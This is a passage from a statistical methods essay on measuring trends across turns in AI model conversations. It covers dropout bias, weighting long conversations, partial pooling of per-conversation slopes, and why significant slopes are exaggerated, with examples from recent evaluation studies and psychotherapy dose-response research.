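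The bias also depends on how closely length and level are correlated. The Incidental Economist's *Fixed vs. random effects. (Or, how to have fun at a party.)* quotes a rule of thumb from the political scientists Clark and Linzer. When a predictor varies mostly within units, the choice between random and fixed effects matters only if the predictor is extremely highly correlated with the unit effects. In the example, length predicts level perfectly. If levels varied with a standard deviation of 1 among conversations of the same length, the correlation would be about 0.65 and the false slope only about 0.01. But adding length as a predictor is so easy that there is rarely a reason to rely on the bias being small, provided that the scores don't determine when a conversation ends.

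### When a bad reply ends the conversation

Suppose each reply has a 20% chance of being bad, at every turn and in every conversation, and that users leave after the first bad reply or after 20 turns. Among the conversations that reach a given turn, 80% of replies are good, so the pooled slope is correctly zero. But in every conversation that ends early, the only bad reply comes last. With a separate intercept for each conversation, the estimated slope is therefore −4.5 percentage points per turn. Centring the turn number or adding length as a predictor gives the same false decline.

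The opposite error appears if conversations differ in their risk. If half have a 10% chance of a bad reply at each turn and the other half 40%, the share of bad replies is 25% at turn 1, 15% at turn 5 and 11% at turn 10, because the riskier conversations end sooner. The model seems to improve, although the risk within each conversation stays constant.

So the right method depends on why conversations end:

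| What decides the ending | Pooled slope | Slope within conversations | Mixed-effects model without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit unrelated to the scores | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The conversation's stable level | Biased | Correct | Partly biased |
| Scores already in the data | Biased if conversations differ | Biased | Correct if the model is right |
| Something unrecorded that also affects later scores | Biased | Usually biased | Biased |

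The third row holds because the probability of the data splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{scores, ending})=P(\text{scores})\times P(\text{ending}\mid\text{scores so far})$$

If the second factor contains none of the parameters of the score model, maximum likelihood gives the same estimates with or without it, and statisticians call the ending *ignorable*. The team has to include every score up to and including the last one, and the model has to describe the scores correctly. Adding length as a predictor removes this protection, because length then depends partly on the scores.

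Even a correct likelihood can't always show whether the risk of a bad reply changes during a conversation. If one bad reply always ends the conversation, the data contain only conversation lengths. A constant risk that differs between conversations can produce exactly the same distribution of lengths as a risk that falls during every conversation. The estimated trend then depends entirely on the assumed distribution of risks. The data are more informative if users sometimes stay after a bad reply, or if scores range from 0 to 10.

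The ending is not ignorable if it depends on something that the scores don't show, such as a user's growing irritation, and if that also predicts what the later scores would have been. A joint model handles this by adding an equation for the ending to the equation for the scores:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{ends after }t)}{P(\text{continues})}=\gamma_0+\gamma_1\left[(\alpha+u_c)+(\beta+v_c)\,d_t\right]+\gamma_2\,y_{ct}$$

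The bracketed term is the conversation's underlying score at turn $t$, without the noise of the single reply. Both equations contain the same $u_c$ and $v_c$, so an early ending is evidence about the conversation's level and slope. If $\gamma_1$ is zero, the ending depends only on the recorded score, and the ordinary mixed-effects model is enough.

A joint model relies on an assumption that nobody can check fully, because there are no scores after a conversation ends. The estimate of $\gamma_1$ comes from the assumed shape of the trend and distribution of the random effects. The model is therefore most useful for seeing how much the slope changes under different assumptions. In a simulation, the team can avoid the problem by continuing every conversation to a fixed length.

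Some datasets omit the answer that made a user leave. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied whether users accept, check or challenge a model's answers, using 489,283 answers, each paired with the user's next message. They had to exclude answers without a next message, so a user who silently gives up never counts as dissatisfied with the final answer. They state that their results apply only to exchanges in which the user replied.

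Biswas and Lin's data could also produce a composition effect. Conversations in ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats, contain 6.9 pairs on average, and users checked or challenged 30.3% of the answers that could be checked. In WildChat the figures are 3.3 pairs and 25.2%. In a simple plot against turn number, checking and challenging would tend to rise because ShareChat makes up a larger share of the later turns. Biswas and Lin don't claim such a trend, and their regressions include turn position and the model. They also found that the apparent persistence of checking and challenging from one turn to the next became much smaller once they separated differences between conversations from the order of turns.

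### The dose curve in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers have argued about the same problem with sessions in place of turns. In 1986, Howard and colleagues treated one session as a unit of dose and estimated how many sessions it took for half of outpatients to improve. *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions* recounts that their work produced a curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens. The curve suggests that each session helps a patient less than the one before.

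Baldwin, Berkeljon and colleagues (2009), in *Rates of Change in Naturalistic Psychotherapy*, object that most research on this curve combined patients with different total numbers of sessions and implicitly assumed that they all improved at the same rate. In the rival "good-enough level" model, patients stay until they feel well enough, so those who improve quickly leave early, and the rate of change is related to the total number of sessions.

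This can produce the flattening curve even if every patient improves at a constant rate. Suppose all patients need to improve by 12 points. A third gain four points per session and leave after three sessions, a third gain two and leave after six, and a third gain one and leave after 12. The average gain per session among those still in therapy is 2.3 points in sessions 1–3, 1.5 in sessions 4–6 and 1.0 after that.

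Grouping clients by their total number of sessions gives a different result from the dose curve. *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration* covers 1,868 clients who attended between one and 12 sessions. The share with reliable and clinically significant improvement did not increase with the number of sessions. This is hard to explain if everyone follows the same dose curve, but it would be expected if people stop when they have improved enough.

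All of these clients had planned endings, so the result does not cover people who stopped coming. Those people may well differ, because *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* found that outcomes depended on whether patients completed their therapy. Some of the flattening is also real. According to *Beyond Usage Time*, a review of digital therapies, fewer than 20% of patients tend to improve in a straight line, and many make large gains early on.

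The team can use the same grouping and draw a separate curve for conversations of, say, 5–9, 10–14 and 15–20 turns. If the curves are parallel but at different heights, a common within-conversation slope describes them well. If their slopes differ, an average slope hides the difference, and its value depends on how much weight the long conversations get. A change only in each group's last turn or two suggests that the scores affect when users leave.

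### How recent studies computed their trends

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of emotional intelligence built from 200 conversations of five to 11 turns between 11 people and various language models. The participants answered yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether it acknowledged their feelings. Eleven other models then read the conversations turn by turn and predicted those answers. Their accuracy fell from 0.866 in the first third of a conversation to 0.832 in the last third.

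Every conversation contributes to all three thirds, so the decline can't be a composition effect. Its uncertainty is less clear, because the bootstrap treats the 2,200 combinations of model and conversation as independent, although all 11 models read the same 200 conversations. Lubrano and colleagues describe the decline as significant for nine models, but report that tests within single models are not significant after correction for multiple testing. The questions that participants considered relevant may also have become harder to answer later in the conversations.

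The same study compared 162 conversations of up to six turns with 38 longer ones and found no significant difference in accuracy. This is consistent with the decline within conversations. In a six-turn conversation, the midpoints of the first and last thirds are four turns apart, so a fall of 0.034 is less than 0.01 per turn. Lengthening a conversation from six turns to eight raises its average turn number by one, so its average accuracy would be less than one percentage point lower. 38 conversations are far too few to detect that difference, and Lubrano and colleagues warn of low statistical power. If accuracy depends on a turn's relative position in the conversation, not its number, average accuracy would be the same in short and long conversations.

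**Mental-health conversations.** In *Reasoning Is Not All You Need*, Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2025) report a "performance drop with increasing turns in the conversation". When only an exact match with the correct diagnosis counted, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 29.6% lower when it sent 10–15 messages to a simulated patient than when it sent 5–10. The two ranges appear to come from different conversations. The procedure moves on to the diagnosis partly based on which facts the model has gathered, so conversations can run longer when the facts emerge slowly. Those cases may also be harder to diagnose. If so, the drop would reflect the difficulty of the cases rather than a decline in the model's performance during a conversation.

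**Matching the other speaker's style.** Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much users and ChatGPT match each other's word use in WildChat conversations of two to ten exchanges in eight languages. The measure compares how often a speaker uses a type of word right after the other speaker has used it with how often they use it overall. To look for a trend, Blevins regressed this measure on turn position, separately for each language, speaker and type of word. Ten of 32 slopes were significant at the 5% level, but some were positive and others negative. In Russian, both users and models matched each other's function words more as conversations went on, and in Portuguese both did so less. Blevins concludes that there is no consistent pattern and that most fluctuations look like noise.

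The lack of a common direction is good evidence against a general trend. But ten of the 32 tests are significant, and chance would produce only about 1.6 if the tests were valid. Five are significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce about 0.3. Some languages may have real trends, or the tests may be too lenient. Another possible cause is that the mix of conversations changes between turns, because a two-exchange conversation contributes nothing to turn 8. Repeating the analysis with only the conversations that reach turn 8 would test this.

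In a study of 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, Chen and others did report that users' personal pronouns became progressively more like the model's. According to Blevins, they measured whether speakers grew more similar to their own partner than to speakers in random other conversations. Both results can be true, because if users adapt to the model by the same small amount at every turn, Blevins's measure stays flat while the similarity builds up. The effect did not appear in the other features that Chen and others examined.

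Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, studied whether two speakers' sentences become similarly complex. They divided each dialogue into eight phases, calculated the distance between the speakers' complexity profiles in each phase, and fitted a line to the eight values for each dataset. The distance fell in English and German human–model dialogues, with p-values below 0.001. When they dropped dialogues with fewer than 24 turns, the English trend remained but the German one was no longer significant. A trend in Japanese conversations between people also disappeared when they excluded short dialogues.

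Dividing every dialogue into the same number of phases prevents the composition effect, since each dialogue contributes to each phase. The effect therefore can't explain the lost German result. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the sample size, which fell from 234 dialogues to 12. This is plausible, so the German data neither confirm nor refute a trend in long dialogues.

The distance measure could also have contributed to the original trend. If a phase contains only one turn per speaker, the published formula gives a distance of zero whatever the speakers say. With two or more turns, the distance can be larger. A dialogue with 12 turns per speaker can't be split evenly into eight phases. If the extra turns went to the early phases, the distance would fall towards the end even if neither speaker adapted, and this would affect short dialogues most. Giving every phase the same number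 of turns would rule out this explanation.

The minimum length also limits which conversations the results apply to. Only dialogues with at least eight turns per speaker qualified, which left 7,850 of 476,737 English conversations (1.6%). Any trend in them describes unusually long conversations, since the average English conversation in the source data has fewer than two turns per speaker, too few to show a trend.

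## Why claimed slopes shrink after correction

A trend can look weaker after correction even if its slope hasn't shrunk, because sometimes only the interval around the estimate widens. In other cases the estimate itself changes, because the corrected method gives long conversations less weight. A mixed-effects model also pulls the slopes of individual conversations towards the average. Even when two studies both use the right standard errors, the second often finds a smaller slope, because statistically significant estimates tend to be too large. Adding more conversations narrows the interval but doesn't fix a weighting that is wrong for the question being studied.

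### The same slope with a wider interval

If all conversations are equally long, neither clustering by conversation nor adding random slopes changes the estimate of a linear trend. The team's slope is 0.025 points per turn before and after correction, but the 95% interval widens from about (0.005, 0.045) in the pooled regression to about (−0.005, 0.055). The best estimate is still a rise of about half a point over 20 turns, so it would be wrong to say that the trend disappeared. However, the data are now also compatible with a rise of one point or a very slight fall.

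Correcting for clustering can also make effects lose significance outside conversations. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether politically loaded wording shifts the stance of ten language models. They used single prompts on ten topics in up to three countries, so they clustered by topic. They write that clustering changes standard errors and significance, "not the coefficients themselves". Of 40 effects (ten models, two answer formats, and either loaded terms or slanted premises), 38 stayed significant after clustering. One of the two exceptions was the effect of slanted premises on Command A's multiple-choice answers. It remained 0.37 points on a five-point scale, but its p-value rose from 0.017 to 0.102.

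Standard errors grew much more for some models than for others. For the same kind of effect, GPT-6 Luna's standard error hardly changed, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's grew by a factor of about 1.7. That is close to the largest increase clustering could produce here, which suggests that Gemini reacted to a topic in much the same way in every country. The published p-values appear to use a normal distribution, although with ten clusters they should use a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. With that distribution, the p-value for Mistral Large's multiple-choice premise effect rises from 0.009 to about 0.03, and DeepSeek's rises from 0.014 to about 0.04. Both effects remain significant, so the count of 38 does not change.

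In another part of the study, the prompts described a user by ideology, race, gender, age and education. Clustering by survey question and by user profile increased the standard errors of the 176 coefficients for these traits by a median factor of 2.8. Twenty-eight coefficients lost significance and one gained it. The standard errors for ideology grew the most, by a factor of 8 to 19, but all 16 ideology coefficients kept p-values below 0.001 because the effects are large.

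The extra widening for ideology can't be due only to the limited number of profiles, the explanation Macmillan-Scott and colleagues give. Each profile answered at most 116 questions, so errors shared within a profile could widen a standard error by at most a factor of the square root of 116, or about 10.8. The factor of 19 probably arises because stated ideology affects the answers to some questions much more than others, which is the same problem as conversations having different slopes.

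If an estimate changes even though all conversations have the same length, something besides the standard error must have changed. In Timoneda's audit, clustering leaves the effect of the user's identity on DeepSeek's abortion stance at 1.53. Counting each refusal as a neutral score of 5, instead of leaving refusals out, lowers it to 0.36. For Claude, the same recoding lowers the effect from 0.30 to 0.02, and for Gemma's answers on climate change it raises the effect from 0.20 to 0.69. The estimates that leave refusals out measure how the stance varies when the assistant gives one, while the recoded estimates measure how it varies over all replies.

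### How much a long conversation counts

When conversations differ in length, the choice of method affects the estimate as well as its standard error. If each conversation has its own intercept, a regression with one common slope gives

$$\hat b=\frac{\sum_c S_c\,\hat b_c}{\sum_c S_c},\qquad S_c=\frac{m_c(m_c^2-1)}{12}$$

where $\hat b_c$ is the slope fitted to conversation $c$ alone and $m_c$ is its number of turns. The weight $S_c$ grows roughly with the cube of the length. It is 665 for 20 turns and 83,325 for 100, so the longer conversation counts 125 times as much. The plain pooled regression uses the same weights for change within conversations, and the composition effect comes on top.

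A random-slope model weights each conversation by the inverse of the variance of its fitted slope:

$$w_c=\frac{1}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_r^2/S_c}$$

In the running example, the slope variance is 0.0064 and the residual variance is 1.44, so the weight $w_c$ is 117 for a conversation of 20 turns and 156 for one of 100, only 1.3 times as much. Extra turns soon add little weight because even a perfectly measured slope is only one draw from a population of varying slopes.

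Suppose 39 conversations of 20 turns have an average slope of zero, and one conversation of 100 turns rises by 0.05 points per turn. The long conversation has 76% of the weight in the common-slope regression, so that regression gives a slope of 0.038. If all conversations start at the same average level, the plain pooled regression gives 0.051, which is steeper than the only conversation that rises. The random-slope model gives about 0.002.

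A cluster-robust standard error is too small here because the common line follows the long conversation so closely that that conversation's weighted residuals are small. The formula would typically give a standard error of about 0.010, which would make the slope of 0.038 look highly significant. But across repeated studies, each with a different long conversation, the estimate would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.061. The conversation bootstrap does better, because about 36% of the resamples omit the long conversation and the slope in those is close to zero. The simplest check is to refit the regression without the longest conversation.

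Real collections of chats can be far more uneven in length. Schessl notes that long conversations dominate a pooled analysis but add few independent observations. For example, 500 turn pairs with a lag-1 correlation of 0.94 carry about as much information as 15 independent pairs. In a pooled correlation like his, the longest conversation (507 turn pairs) has about 14 times as many rows as one of median length (about 36). In a common-slope regression on turn number, the longest conversation would count about 2,800 times as much as the median one.

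The best weighting depends on the claim. This table adds a second case, in which ten of the 40 conversations have 100 turns and all ten rise by 0.05 per turn, while the other 30 again average zero:

| Weight of each conversation | Slope with one long conversation | Slope with ten long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| $S_c$, roughly the cube of its length | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| Its number of turns | 0.006 | 0.031 |
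| Random-slope model | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| Equal weight | 0.001 | 0.013 |

For a claim about the typical conversation, each conversation should have equal weight, or the random-slope model should be used if short conversations have very noisy slopes. For a claim about the typical turn, conversations should be weighted in proportion to their length. Weighting by the cube of length is efficient if every conversation has the same true slope, but otherwise the result is unlikely to describe a population anyone would ask about. With ten long conversations, the drop in slope from 0.049 to 0.015 doesn't mean the original trend was an error, because scores do rise in the long conversations. Reporting the two groups separately would be more informative.

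Correction can also make a slope steeper. In the earlier example of a score that settles at a plateau, the fitted slope was −0.184 for 10-turn conversations and −0.017 for 40-turn conversations. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both, the common-slope regression gives −0.020, because the long conversations get nearly all the weight. A random-slope model with the example's variances gives −0.054.

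### Partial pooling and the slopes of single conversations

A team may also want to know which conversations drifted. A mixed-effects model estimates each conversation's slope by partial pooling, which pulls it towards the average. Compared with the slopes of separately fitted lines, most of these estimates will have shrunk, often drastically.

To see how far they should move, suppose we want to predict a conversation's true slope from its fitted slope. In a linear regression of true slopes on fitted ones, the coefficient would be their covariance divided by the variance of the fitted slopes. A fitted slope is the true slope plus independent noise, so the covariance is just the variance of the true slopes, $\sigma_v^2$. The variance of the fitted slopes is the one in the weights $w_c$ above, so the estimate is

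$$\tilde b_c=\hat\beta+\kappa_c\,(\hat b_c-\hat\beta),\qquad \kappa_c=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_r^2/S_c}$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the estimated average slope. The factor $\kappa_c$ is the ratio that Brandmaier and colleagues call growth rate reliability. For a fitted slope of 0.30 and an average of 0.025, the result depends heavily on the number of turns:

| Turns in the conversation | Factor | Estimate after partial pooling |
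|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.29 |

The estimate of 0.04 for five turns has a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.19, which is almost as wide as the range of slopes in the whole population, so it doesn't show that the conversation was stable. Five noisy scores give very little information about a trend, and the model therefore relies on data from other conversations.

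Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 conversations and flags every one with a fitted slope above 0.2. In the example's population, about 14 of the 1,000 have true slopes that steep. With 20 turns per conversation, the rule flags about 29 conversations, ten of which have true slopes above 0.2. With five turns per conversation, it flags about 326, only eight of which do. Reviewers would find little change in most of those 326 transcripts.

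Partial pooling removes nearly all the false alarms, but it can also hide a real outlier. In a five-turn conversation, the fitted slope would have to exceed 4.1 points per turn for the pooled estimate to exceed 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 10, the steepest possible five-turn slope is 3.0, from scores such as 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10. Pooling would shrink that slope to about 0.15, so the developer would not see a flag even though the assistant went from no sycophancy to the maximum.

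The formula shrinks slopes so much because it assumes that true slopes follow a normal distribution, in which a slope of 3.0 is practically impossible. The normal distribution fits poorly if a few conversations collapse while the rest barely change. Suppose 2% of conversations rise by a full point per turn and the rest follow the example's distribution. A normal model fitted to this mixture would shrink an observed five-turn slope of 1.0 to about 0.19. A model with two separate groups would instead give a probability of about one in three that the conversation belongs to the collapsing group, which would be a good reason for a safety team to read the transcript.

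Pooled estimates are better for ranking conversations or predicting how one will continue. If missing a single bad case would do serious harm, it is safer to check the raw scores too, and to flag high scores directly instead of relying on a slope.

The shrinkage factor depends on the estimated variances, which serial correlation distorts. With a lag-1 correlation of 0.5 and 20 turns, the correct factor is 0.55, but a random-slope model with independent residuals would use about 0.85 and shrink the slopes too little. Pooled slopes also vary less than the true slopes, so counting the negative ones gives the wrong share of conversations that decline. In the example, 38% of true slopes are negative, but with five turns per conversation, 47% of fitted slopes and only about 6% of pooled slopes would be negative. The share should come from the estimated average and standard deviation of the true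 slopes.

### Why significant slopes are often too large

A correct standard error doesn't prevent exaggeration if people pay attention only to significant results. Suppose the true average slope is 0.01 and the team's standard error is 0.0146. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.029. Any significant estimate is therefore at least about 2.9 times the size of the true slope, and a later study without this selection will usually find a smaller slope.

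Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose to calculate this for a study's design. The analyst assumes a plausible true effect and works out what would happen in many repetitions with the same standard error. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate (S for sign) is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. For a true slope of 0.01 in the running example, the results are:

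| Test and number of conversations | Chance of a significant result | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 40 | 28% | 2.8 | 8% |
| Corrected, 40 | 10% | 3.6 | 4% |
| Corrected, 160 | 28% | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| Corrected, 672 | 80% | 1.1 | practically none |

Far fewer slopes pass the corrected test than the pooled test, but those that do are more exaggerated because the threshold is higher. So a slope that "survived correction" in a small study may still be several times too large. Only adding more conversations reduces both the exaggeration and the number of real trends missed.

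The assumed effect must come from outside the study, such as larger datasets or results for similar models. The study's own significant estimate is unsuitable because it is probably already too large. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey in which very attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents (p = 0.015). Most known influences on the sex ratio at birth change it by less than 2 points. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would be about eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

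Gelman and Carlin recommend the calculation both before and after data collection. But in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, Gelman (2016) said that he wouldn't typically use these tools himself, because he doesn't want to summarize results by statistical significance. The blog post *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025) criticizes the gap between that remark and the paper's firm recommendation. It quotes Gelman as seeing mainly "rhetorical value" in the calculations, for designing studies and interpreting reported results. If a field reports only its significant slopes, those slopes will be too steep on average, whether or not anyone computes a ratio.

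Selection can inflate a slope estimate even when no one applies a significance test. If a team measures six models that all have a true slope of 0.01, each with a standard error of 0.0146, the steepest of the six estimates will average about 0.028. A headline about "the model that drifts most" therefore tends to overstate that model's drift. Selection may also be one reason effects were a median 23% smaller in Schessl's held-out conversations, though he points to the subtler manipulation in that set.

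### What a report has to show

Readers can tell these explanations apart if the report contains the right numbers:

| What changed | Most likely reason | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| The interval, but not the slope | Dependence between turns | Number of conversations and both standard errors |
| The slope itself, in data with unequal lengths | Different weights, or a composition effect | Range of lengths, and slopes for short and long conversations |
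| The slopes of single conversations | Partial pooling | Fitted and pooled slopes, and the number of turns behind each |
| The slope in a later study | Selection, or a different population | Every model and measure tested, including those without a trend |

Schessl's checklist for reporting turn-level results includes the lag-1 correlation, the effective sample size, a test that allows for clustering, and the share of pooled findings that fail that test. The share is useful in a study with dozens of associations, but not for judging a single slope. For a trend over turns, the standard deviation of the fitted slopes is more useful than the lag-1 correlation, because readers can calculate the standard error from it when the conversations are equally long.

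Two sentences are enough to report the running example: "In 40 conversations of 20 turns each, sycophancy rose by an average of 0.025 points per turn, and the slopes of individual conversations had a standard deviation of 0.0925. The standard error is 0.010 if all turns are treated as independent and 0.0146 with clustering by conversation (95% interval −0.005 to 0.055)." If conversations vary in length, the report should also give the shortest, median and longest lengths, the average slope with each conversation weighted equally, and the estimate without the longest conversation.
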